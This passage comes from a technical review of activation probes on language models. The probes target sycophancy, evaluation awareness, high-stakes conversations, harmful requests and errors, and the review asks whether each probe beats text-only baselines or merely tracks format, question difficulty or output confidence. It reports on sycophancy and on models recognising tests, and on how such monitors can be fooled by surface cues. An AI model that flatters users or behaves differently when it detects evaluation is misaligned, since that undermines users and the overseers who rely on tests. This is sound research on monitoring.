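| Sycophancy about opinions, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy about facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Sycophancy about opinions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Decision to speak, Qwen3-8B before reasoning | 0.631 | 0.664 |
| Decision to speak, Qwen3-8B after reasoning | 0.631 | 0.976 |
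| Decision to speak, Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to decide without reasoning | 0.621 | 0.997 |

Baez and colleagues put the margin at 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. Gemma's wording nearly reveals the label: one sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and one that isn't sycophantic begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." In the study's main finding, a Gemma probe trained on sycophancy about facts still scored 0.91 on sycophancy about opinions, while the equivalent Llama probe fell to 0.61. The researchers infer that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama doesn't. But if Gemma apologises in similar words in both cases, a probe that detects apologies would transfer just as well. Testing the text classifier on the kind of sycophancy it wasn't trained on would help settle this, but the researchers report no such test.

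In the second study, the margin before reasoning is 0.03, which is within the error bars. After reasoning it is 0.345, but that comparison is uneven because the text classifier had only the prompt, while the probe could be recovering the decision from the reasoning the model had already written. Mendi and Bent warn that probes at the end of the reasoning may pick up what the model has just written. A fair baseline would include both the prompt and the reasoning. The fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it writes no reasoning, so both classifiers work from the same prompt. Its margin of 0.376 must come from something the word counts missed, perhaps the decision the model is about to output.

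Mendi and Bent also found that, in their own dataset, the moments when the assistant should speak came from scripted scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe trained on the mixture could tell the two kinds of conversation apart without detecting any decision. The scores in the table come from comparisons within one kind of scenario, which lowered the probe's score before reasoning to close to that of the text.

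Testing on data from new sources can widen a probe's margin over a text-based classifier, because cues in the training text may not carry over. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, with training examples from GPT-4o. A classifier that only counts words labelled 88.9% of the examples correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. The researchers removed the examples most easily classified by such words, then tested the probe on six other datasets, which included medical notes and social media posts, many of them about mental health. The probe's average AUROC on these datasets was 0.916, far above that of the best classifier based on word statistics.

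Even so, single words could sway this probe. It gave a high-stakes score to a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but a low-stakes score when the researchers deleted "emergency". Outperforming a word-count baseline by a large margin shows that a probe uses information beyond word counts, but it may still use them too.

The measured margin between probes and text classifiers can depend on the test set. Tsatsos reports that Wang and colleagues (not the OpenAI group) had found that word-count classifiers matched probes for malicious requests, and that both failed on new kinds of data. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Those words therefore don't show which requests are unsafe,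 and the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set of 2,474 prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that were written to sound harmful, so at least part of what they detect is the appearance of harm.

### What a margin leaves open

A probe that only matches its text baseline may still be using information other than the wording. Suppose the probe and the text classifier each catch 80 of 100 errors. If they catch the same 80, combining them gains nothing. If their misses are independent, they catch 96 between them, but with more false alarms. Fitting a classifier on both inputs can distinguish these cases. So can testing on new data where the old wording no longer predicts the label, such as the arithmetic questions on which the trivia probe beat its text baseline. McKenzie and colleagues often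 got better results by averaging a probe's score with a small language model's, even when that model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests the two made different errors.

A strong text baseline also leaves little room for a probe to do better, since even a perfect probe can add only 0.03 to a baseline score of 0.97. Some labels are based only on the text. GPT-5 assigned the sycophancy labels by reading the conversations, so a good enough text classifier could recover all of them. A probe that does no better than the text baseline can still detect sycophantic replies well, but it provides no evidence of a hidden state behind them.

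Beating a weak baseline, however, proves little. Counts of single words ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "the model deceived the user" from "the user deceived the model". By default, the widely used software package scikit-learn also discards capitalization, punctuation and one-character words. This removes the letters that label multiple-choice options, which are among the clearest signs of a benchmark. Tsatsos tried four text classifiers, and the best one used sequences of three to five characters, which whole-word counts would have missed. Kazei says the study's own baselines are probably a lower bound on what a general text classifier could extract.

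A much stronger baseline is a language model that reads the same text and judges it. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B directly whether each conversation was high-stakes, it scored 0.929, slightly above the 0.916 for a probe on its activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did slightly better, scoring 0.887 against 0.877 for the prompted model. The 70B probe therefore scores far above word statistics but slightly below the prompted 70B model. It also takes around a million times less compute to run than that model, and many operators would accept a small loss of accuracy for that saving. A probe's margin over a baseline is hard to interpret without knowing what the baseline is and how much compute it uses.

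### Crossing the label with the format

A crossed design includes every combination of label and format, which breaks the link between them that subtracting a baseline leaves in place. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design to study evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
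| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Chat prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

Two of the four cells are easy to fill, because evaluations in benchmark format and deployment prompts in casual format already exist. The other two need proxies. For casual evaluations, Devbunova used only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, selected chat prompts that could plausibly become exam questions and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or word problems. Devbunova instructed it to keep the original task and not mention a test.

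Length would have been an easy cue, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat prompts 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew a matching number of chat prompts from each, which gave 1,076 prompts per class. This is stricter than equalising the average length, as Baez and colleagues did, because two classes can have the same average when one contains all the very short and very long examples. The matching covered only the benchmark questions and the original chat prompts. The rewritten prompts were slightly longer, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

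Devbunova then trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions against chat prompts, and another on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probes classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat prompts | Rewritten chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
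| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the chat prompts rewritten in benchmark style as evaluations, and none of the MuTual lines, so it was sorting prompts by format. Other layers gave nearly the same result. Tone made little difference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat prompts in formal academic prose without adding a template, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. Some of the first benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of those as evaluations. Removing the answers raised the figure to 94% or more, which again suggests that the probe was detecting a clean template.

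Training on the crossed data cut the error on rewritten prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%, which shows that the probe was no longer relying on format alone. Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but the source of a prompt still predicts its label perfectly. Every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT chat, and every evaluation prompt came from one of four named datasets. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and Devbunova reports no text-only baseline that would show how recognisable those sources are.

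Two results suggest that the crossed probe learned to recognise sources. It classified 100% of the MuTual lines as evaluations, even though the opening line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, contains little to suggest a test. It also classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although both are benchmarks for testing whether models comply with harmful requests. A more demanding experiment would be to hold out whole datasets, for example by training on MMLU and MuTual and testing on evaluations from other sources. Devbunova also used only linear probes and a single model, which leaves open whether models represent being evaluated in some other way.

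### Matched prompt pairs

Another way to break the link is to write prompts in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction is the average difference between their activations:

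$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{user}} - h_i^{\text{evaluator}}\right)$$

The subtraction cancels anything that a shared topic or length adds equally to both activations. The direction therefore can't have picked up the layout of benchmarks from its training data, whereas the standard probe in Devbunova's experiment did. When applied without refitting to real chats and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

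Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built this way. However, only the 16 training pairs are matched. As they acknowledge, the chats and benchmark prompts in the test set still differ in topic, style and length. A direction can correlate with those differences without being fitted to them, and Noël's experiments showed that a different framing can change the result. Some of the layer scores also fit poorly with a stable sense of being tested. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction ranked the prompts the wrong way round more often than not. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that.

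Steering gives some support for the intended reading. When the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluator side, models made more remarks about being tested. A judge's average rating rose by at most about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 3. This connects the direction to the idea of evaluation, but it doesn't show that the same idea separates chats from MASK prompts. Testing that would require test prompts as closely matched as the training pairs.

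Matching also removes only the cues that researchers thought of. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, the phrasing of the pushback, the number of turns, whether the user asked a question, where the reply ended, whether the user wrote in the first person, and total length. Their text classifier still scored 0.97 on Gemma's replies about facts. A text-only baseline is worth running even on matched data because it can reveal cues the researchers missed.

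## Separating what the model knows from how hard the question is

A text-only baseline can miss the difficulty of a question, because difficulty often depends on knowledge that the words don't supply. One dataset in the trivia probe study includes the question "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The same question about Paris differs by one word. A classifier trained on neither name can't predict which question is harder, but a language model can, because Paris appears far more often in its training text. A probe can therefore beat every word-count baseline just by recognising questions that most models get wrong.

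Question difficulty alone can produce a high score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) rated each of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at a problem by how often its other attempts at that problem succeeded. Although this rating used no information about the attempt being rated, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, within the range published for probes. Activations also contain information about difficulty. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe for problem difficulty still correlated positively with difficulty after controlling for next-token uncertainty. Removing the effect of output confidence from a probe's score may therefore not remove the effect of difficulty.

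### Question-side and model-side information

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) divides the information in an activation into two kinds. Question-side information, such as the question's subject and format, is available to any model that reads the question. Model-side information, such as whether the model has the knowledge needed to answer, is specific to one model. For example, a model that is weak on history may still know a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that uses only the question's subject will predict that the model will answer a question about Lincoln incorrectly, while a probe that uses model-side information could predict that it will answer correctly.

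Seo and colleagues found several shortcuts in common datasets that let a probe predict whether a model will answer correctly using only information about the question. The simplest is the question's subject. Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some domains of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and nearly everything wrong in others. The second is the type of question. On the Mintaka dataset, the same model answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of numerical ones. The third comes from incomplete answer keys. For a ParaRel question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, the only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Many good answers to such questions are marked wrong, so a probe can predict these "errors" by recognising questions about fields of work.

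Dates can have the same effect. Kazei points out that if a dataset combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. Kazei's dataset therefore also includes obscure older questions, which the model often gets wrong.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Since nobody can list every shortcut, Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE):

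1. *Train the ordinary probe.* Save Llama's activations just before it answers each question, and train a small neural network to predict whether the answer will be correct.
2. *Embed the questions with another model.* They use Sentence-BERT, which turns text into a vector. It has only 22.7 million parameters, so it should share little of Llama's factual knowledge.
3. *Predict Llama's errors from those vectors.* Train a second network of the same type, with the same labels. Its score is the AQE.
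4. *Subtract.* The probe's score minus the AQE is the estimated contribution of model-side information.

On ParaRel, the probe's AUROC was 0.888. Sentence-BERT, which had no access to Llama, scored 0.826. This second score is the AQE, and the difference of 0.062 is attributed to the model rather than the question. Sentence-BERT's margin over chance was 84% of the probe's. Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

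Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts by dropping question types that are easy to guess or by testing on subjects that were absent from the training data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, with differences calculated before rounding. Explain is a dataset of requests to explain a named person, work or event. The paper gives two AQE values for the original HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts.

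| Dataset | AQE | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, as above with new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.684 or 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.122 or 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
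| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The probe's score fell in every dataset when the shortcuts were removed. The difference between the probe's score and AQE usually grew, and Seo and colleagues infer that probes use model-side information more when question-side cues are weak.

This inference depends on additivity, the assumption that the probe's score is the sum of a question-side part and a model-side part. AUROC doesn't add up like that, partly because it can't exceed 1. If the two signals are independent, normally distributed and equally spread in both classes, the best combination of them scores

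$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{z_Q^2 + z_M^2}\right)$$

where $z_Q$ and $z_M$ are the values at which $\Phi$, again the cumulative normal distribution, equals the AUROC of the question-side and model-side signals alone. If each signal scores 0.80 alone, together they score 0.88, and subtraction credits the model side with 0.08. If the question-side signal drops to 0.60 and the model-side signal stays the same, together they score 0.81, and subtraction credits the model side with 0.21.

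The formula reverses the conclusion for ParaRel. It implies that the model-side signal alone would score 0.78 on the original data and 0.69 on new subjects, so the signal shrank even though the difference in AUROC doubled. The real signals are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that differences in AUROC can't be compared across datasets whose baselines differ this much.

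The method also assumes that Sentence-BERT captures all the question-side information. It can probably identify a question's subject, but it may not register that Hungerford is obscure. Many larger models would, so the subtraction counts as model-side some information that isn't specific to Llama. The measured gain from activations also depends heavily on the baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, activations added 0.153 AUROC to a baseline of log-probabilities, but only about 0.05 once the baseline included features of the question. The paper cautions that this drop doesn't measure how much of the activations' information is difficulty.

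### Using a second model's activations

A stronger control replaces Sentence-BERT with a full language model. A self-probe predicts a model's correctness from that model's own activations, and an external probe predicts the same thing from another model's activations. Both probes use the same questions and labels, so if the external probe does equally well, there is no evidence that the self-probe uses anything specific to its model.

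Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a version of this comparison with whole language models instead of probes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer MMLU benchmark questions correctly. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies aren't very informative, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right and always predicting "correct" would do about as well. The AUROCs are more informative. When predicting Llama's results, Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen 0.753. When predicting Qwen's results, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama 0.732, so self-prediction had a small advantage in one of the two cases.

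When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen scored 0.875 at predicting whether Llama was correct, while Llama itself scored only 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise wrong answers. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge. They used three models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They also used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces only embeddings, as another source for external probes. Three datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). They took activations from the last token of each question at every fifth layer, trained a logistic regression on each layer's activations,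 and averaged the AUROCs over layers.

On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage over external probes. External probes matched them for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than the external ones on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best source for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that they represent questions better in general.

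Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the self-probes' advantage was hidden because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma will succeed, they also predict Llama's success most of the time, so an external probe can score well on Llama even if Llama's activations contain a private signal.

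### Scoring only the disagreements

To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the training questions but scored them only on the disagreement subset, where one model is right and the other is wrong. The table compares the self-probe's AUROC with that of the best external probe on this subset. The results come from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as a source of external probes.

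| Model whose errors the probes predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

Self-probes did better in all nine factual comparisons and worse in all three on MATH. Seven of the nine factual gaps were statistically significant, and all nine were significant in the main experiment, which did not include the 32B model. The factual gap was close to zero in early layers and became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, which is consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory.

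Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual gap as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the distance between the external probe's score and a perfect score. For example, if the external probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe scores 0.534, the gap is 6.8%, because 0.034 is 6.8% of the remaining 0.50.

### Does the subset favour self-probes?

A small example shows why a gap on this subset is hard to interpret. Two models, A and B, answer 100 questions:

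| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

An external probe uses B's activations to predict whether A answers correctly. If it tracks B's correctness perfectly, it is right about A on the 80 questions where the models agree and wrong on the 20 where they disagree. Its accuracy is 80% overall, but on the 20 disputed questions its accuracy and AUROC are both 0. A self-probe on A that detects only difficulty, and can't separate the disputed questions, has an AUROC of 0.5 on them. That is no better than guessing but far above the external probe, even though the self-probe has no private information about A.

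The self-probe therefore has to beat both chance and the external probe. Dividing each difference in the follow-up by the share of the distance closed gives the underlying scores. On the factual disagreements, the self-probes score between about 0.50 and 0.57, and the external probes between about 0.48 and 0.56. Averaging over layers lowers these figures because the early layers contribute little, but the best-layer results still imply only about 0.53 to 0.59 for the self-probes. If these models have private knowledge of their own correctness, linear probes recover very little of it from the question.

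Retraining the probes on the disagreements would remove the external probe's penalty but inflate its accuracy instead. On that subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so an external probe could learn to detect when B is right and predict the opposite for A. In the example, its accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% without any information from A's activations. Ashuach and colleagues avoided retraining for this reason. To avoid both problems, researchers could train one classifier on both models' activations and test whether it beats the external probe on the full test set.

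Ashuach and colleagues also consider whether the gap could come from distribution shift. Disputed questions tend to lie near the edge of a model's ability, where activations might differ in ways that happen to help self-probes. They reply that such a shift should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the external probes lost much more. The follow-up figures only weakly support this. Judging from them, the self-probe for Gemma on TriviaQA fell from about 0.75 on the full set to 0.53 on the disputed questions, and the best external probe fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Both lost more than 0.2, and the penalty in the example could explain why the external probe lost slightly more.

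The null result in mathematics is better evidence that scoring only disagreements does not automatically favour self-probes. If it did, self-probes should also have won in mathematics, where the models disagree more often. They did not win on MATH, and on GSM1K the best-layer results for the three smaller models favoured external probes by 0.09 to 0.145, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 GSM1K questions.

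However, the penalty arises only if an external model's activations contain information about that model's own success. They may contain none at the end of a mathematics question, before any working, so the null result on mathematics is compatible with a penalty on factual questions. A consistent gap on factual questions suggests that at least some of the models do have private information about their own success, since there would be no penalty without it.

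### The dispute over privileged knowledge

Two of the studies already discussed provide the main evidence for an internal signal of correctness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues base their argument on how well their trivia probe transferred to new subjects. They compared it with a text classifier that used OpenAI embeddings, which makes the classifier a form of external probe. The classifier did better on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the probe did better for all six on questions about cities and the birth years of notable people.

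An embedding model may represent fame poorly, though, and fame could explain much of this transfer. For one of the models, the correct answers with the highest probe scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which most language models would know. Comparing against activations from another language model would have been a harder test, and Ashuach and colleagues found that these usually did as well as the model's own activations.

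Orgad and colleagues argue that the signal in the activations becomes stronger once the model has answered. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics, probing the answer instead of the end of the question raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.95. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, found a smaller rise for Qwen3 8B on French questions, from 0.73 to 0.82. These gains are good evidence that the activations contain information beyond the difficulty of the question, but some of that information may be visible in the answer itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten features of the answer's text matched or beat probes on activations.

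Xiao and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They distinguish two kinds of error. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may make up her city of birth, whereas a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between him and the city.

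Cheang and colleagues sorted the model's errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the predictions changed. They counted an error as based on an association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 without a strong association. They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

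| Signal (AUROC) | Errors without an association | Errors based on an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations, three kinds | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views don't measure anything about Llama, yet they come close to the probes on the first kind of error. They fail on the second kind, where the probes do somewhat better but still reach only 0.69 at best, a weak result. The sorting also favours this pattern to some extent, because it defines the two groups by how the model processed the subject's name.

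Cheang and colleagues' results are compatible with the small factual gap that Ashuach and colleagues found. Whether a model recalls a fact is information about the model, even if it doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. A subject's fame would predict most recall failures for every model, and a model's own activations would add information about the few subjects it knows better or worse than other models do. A test by Ashuach and colleagues gives some support for this explanation. When they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the model's activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on factual datasets. Neither study shows that a model can detect when a confident association is false.

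### When a monitor can rely on difficulty

If the aim is to decide which answers a person should check, question difficulty is a legitimate signal, and using it may not require the monitored model's activations. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the graded answers of eight models and used it to decide which of Llama 3 70B's answers to accept. With the error rate among accepted answers held at 5%, this method accepted 30% more answers than selection based on Llama's own confidence. It also worked on models outside the training set. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. The monitor's input includes the answers, so its predictions reflect Qwen's knowledge as well as question difficulty.

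New subjects are a greater risk. On ParaRel, Seo and colleagues' probe fell from 0.888 to 0.703 when the subjects changed, and Orgad and colleagues found that their error detectors transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. Sometimes a predictor still ranks examples well on new data, but its old threshold no longer works. When Xiao and colleagues moved their predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, its AUROC was as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

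A change to the monitored model can also make a difficulty monitor obsolete. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are obscure, and a model gets 40% of those wrong and 5% of the rest. Flagging every obscure question catches 80 of its 120 errors. If an update cuts the error rate on obscure questions to 10%, the same 200 flags catch 20 of 60 errors, and the other 180 are false alarms. An update that damaged the model's knowledge of common subjects would be worse, because the questions would look as easy as before and the monitor would raise no more flags. Detecting this failure requires information from the model itself, as does choosing between two attempts at the same problem, since the difficulty is the same for both.

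## Removing output confidence from the probe's score

Low output confidence is often a sign of error, and it can be measured without a probe. If an error probe only reproduces that measurement, there is little reason to run it. Holding confidence fixed shows how much of the probe's score comes from something other than confidence.

### Why error probes rediscover confidence

A model computes its next-token distribution from the residual stream, so by the final layer the activations must contain whatever determines its confidence. A probe trained to predict errors will tend to use that information, because models are wrong more often when their confidence is low.

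For next-token prediction, the link follows from the definitions. Per-token loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model is well calibrated, each token $v$ comes next with frequency $p_v$, and the average loss is

$$\sum_v p_v\,(-\ln p_v)$$

which is the entropy of the distribution. A model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 will have an average loss of 0.80, the same as the entropy calculated for that distribution earlier. A probe can therefore predict loss well by estimating entropy and nothing else.

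This information is also easy to extract from activations. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear regression on activations recovered the log-probability of the preceding text with moderately high accuracy. Adding that log-probability as an input to a grammaticality probe did little to improve the probe.

Probes and output confidence often predict errors about equally well. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, a code model's probe scored 0.677, while the log-probability of its programs scored 0.703. Similar results don't prove that the two signals overlap. To measure the overlap, we need to know how the probe's score relates to confidence as well as to errors.

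### Partial correlation

Let $s$ be the probe's score, $\ell$ the loss and $c$ the model's uncertainty, for example one minus max-softmax. The partial correlation between $s$ and $\ell$, holding $c$ fixed, is

$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, the probe correlates with loss at 0.50 and with uncertainty at 0.60, and loss correlates with uncertainty at 0.70. If uncertainty were the only link between the probe and loss, we would expect them to correlate at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The actual correlation is 0.08 higher, and dividing that difference by the partial correlation formula's denominator, 0.57, gives a partial correlation of 0.14. The probe looked useful, but controlling for uncertainty removes most of its correlation with loss. If the probe had correlated with uncertainty at 0.50 instead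 of 0.60, the partial correlation would have been 0.24.

We can get the same result from two regressions, one predicting the probe's score from uncertainty and the other predicting loss from uncertainty. We then correlate their residuals, which are the parts the regressions fail to predict. This method can hold several variables fixed at once. If we first replace every value with its rank, we get a rank partial correlation, which doesn't depend on whether we measure confidence as a probability or as its logarithm.

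### Carmichael's protocol

Carmichael applies this control to individual tokens of Wikipedia text, in five steps:

1. *Record three numbers for each token.* These are the loss, max-softmax and the activation norm, which is the length of the residual stream vector at the layer under study.
2. *Predict the loss from the other two.* He fits a linear regression on the training text. In the four models where he compared the coefficients, the predicted loss falls by about 0.5 for every 0.1 rise in max-softmax.
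3. *Label each token by the sign of the residual.* Suppose the regression predicts a loss of 1.2. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the label is positive. If it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.7 and the label is negative. About half of all tokens are positive.
4. *Train a linear probe* to predict this label from the activation.
5. *Score the probe on held-out text.* The score is the rank partial correlation between the probe's output and the actual loss, holding max-softmax and activation norm fixed. This is the confidence-controlled correlation, $\rho_{\text{partial}}$.

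A probe fitted to raw loss would rely heavily on confidence, which is the easiest way to predict loss. Fitting the probe to the residual label instead pushes it to use other information in the activations.

The protocol needs a lot of data. Carmichael's standard is 350 tokens for each number in the activation, or about 270,000 tokens for the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model needed more. Its $\rho_{\text{partial}}$ stayed at about 0.15 up to 450 tokens per number, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Carmichael treats 0.15 or less as no detectable signal, so an experiment with less data could have missed a real signal. With the least data, probes trained from different random starts all had nearly the same low score, so consistent results across runs don't show that there was enough data.

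### How much of the score survives

The table shows how different controls change the correlation with loss in three models. Pythia is a family of open models built for research.

| Held fixed | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Max-softmax | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Max-softmax and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
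| Nonlinear prediction of loss from max-softmax and norm | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Max-softmax, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for max-softmax accounts for most of the drop in the correlation between the probe's score and loss, and controlling for the norm as well removes almost nothing more. To allow for nonlinear effects, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from max-softmax and norm, then controlled for its prediction. This left slightly more of the correlation than the standard control did, so a curved relationship between max-softmax and loss can't explain the remaining correlation.

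Entropy removes more than max-softmax does because max-softmax ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5. If the other half goes to a single token, a calibrated model's average loss is 0.69. If the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 4.15. Max-softmax is 0.5 in both cases, so a probe that can tell them apart will appear to detect something beyond confidence. Entropy comes from the same distribution as max-softmax, so there is no good reason to leave it out of the control.

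Carmichael's main result does not control for entropy. Across 14 models from six families, holding max-softmax and norm fixed removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, from 43.8% for GPT-2 124M to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. (These are reductions in correlation, not shares of variance.) In the three models in the table, adding entropy brings the total removed to 59%, 84% and 80%. The average for all 14 would probably rise too. With entropy included, Qwen 2.5 7B scores 0.103, about the same as Pythia 410M under the standard control, and Carmichael counts Pythia 410M as having no usable signal.

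Raw correlations would also mislead anyone comparing models. Qwen 2.5 7B has a higher raw correlation than GPT-2 but a lower one under every control that includes max-softmax. The probe in these comparisons appears to be the one trained on the residual label, so an ordinary error probe may overlap with confidence even more.

### Testing for circularity

Carmichael uses the same two variables to build the label and to score the probe. The procedure might therefore create its own signal, for instance if flaws in the regression left a pattern in the labels that the probe could learn. He ran six tests to check for this.

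| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the regression on separate documents | $\rho_{\text{partial}}$ changed by at most 0.017 in four models |
| Replace the probe with simple statistics of the activation, such as its norm | −0.110 to −0.002 on GPT-2 |
| Apply the same procedure to Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091, below the detection floor |
| Train the probe on C4, a large collection of web text | −0.029 on Qwen 2.5 7B |
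| Score untrained probes with random weights | −0.055 to 0.023 across 14 models |
| Shuffle the labels before training | 0.014 on average, against 0.292 for the real labels on GPT-2 |

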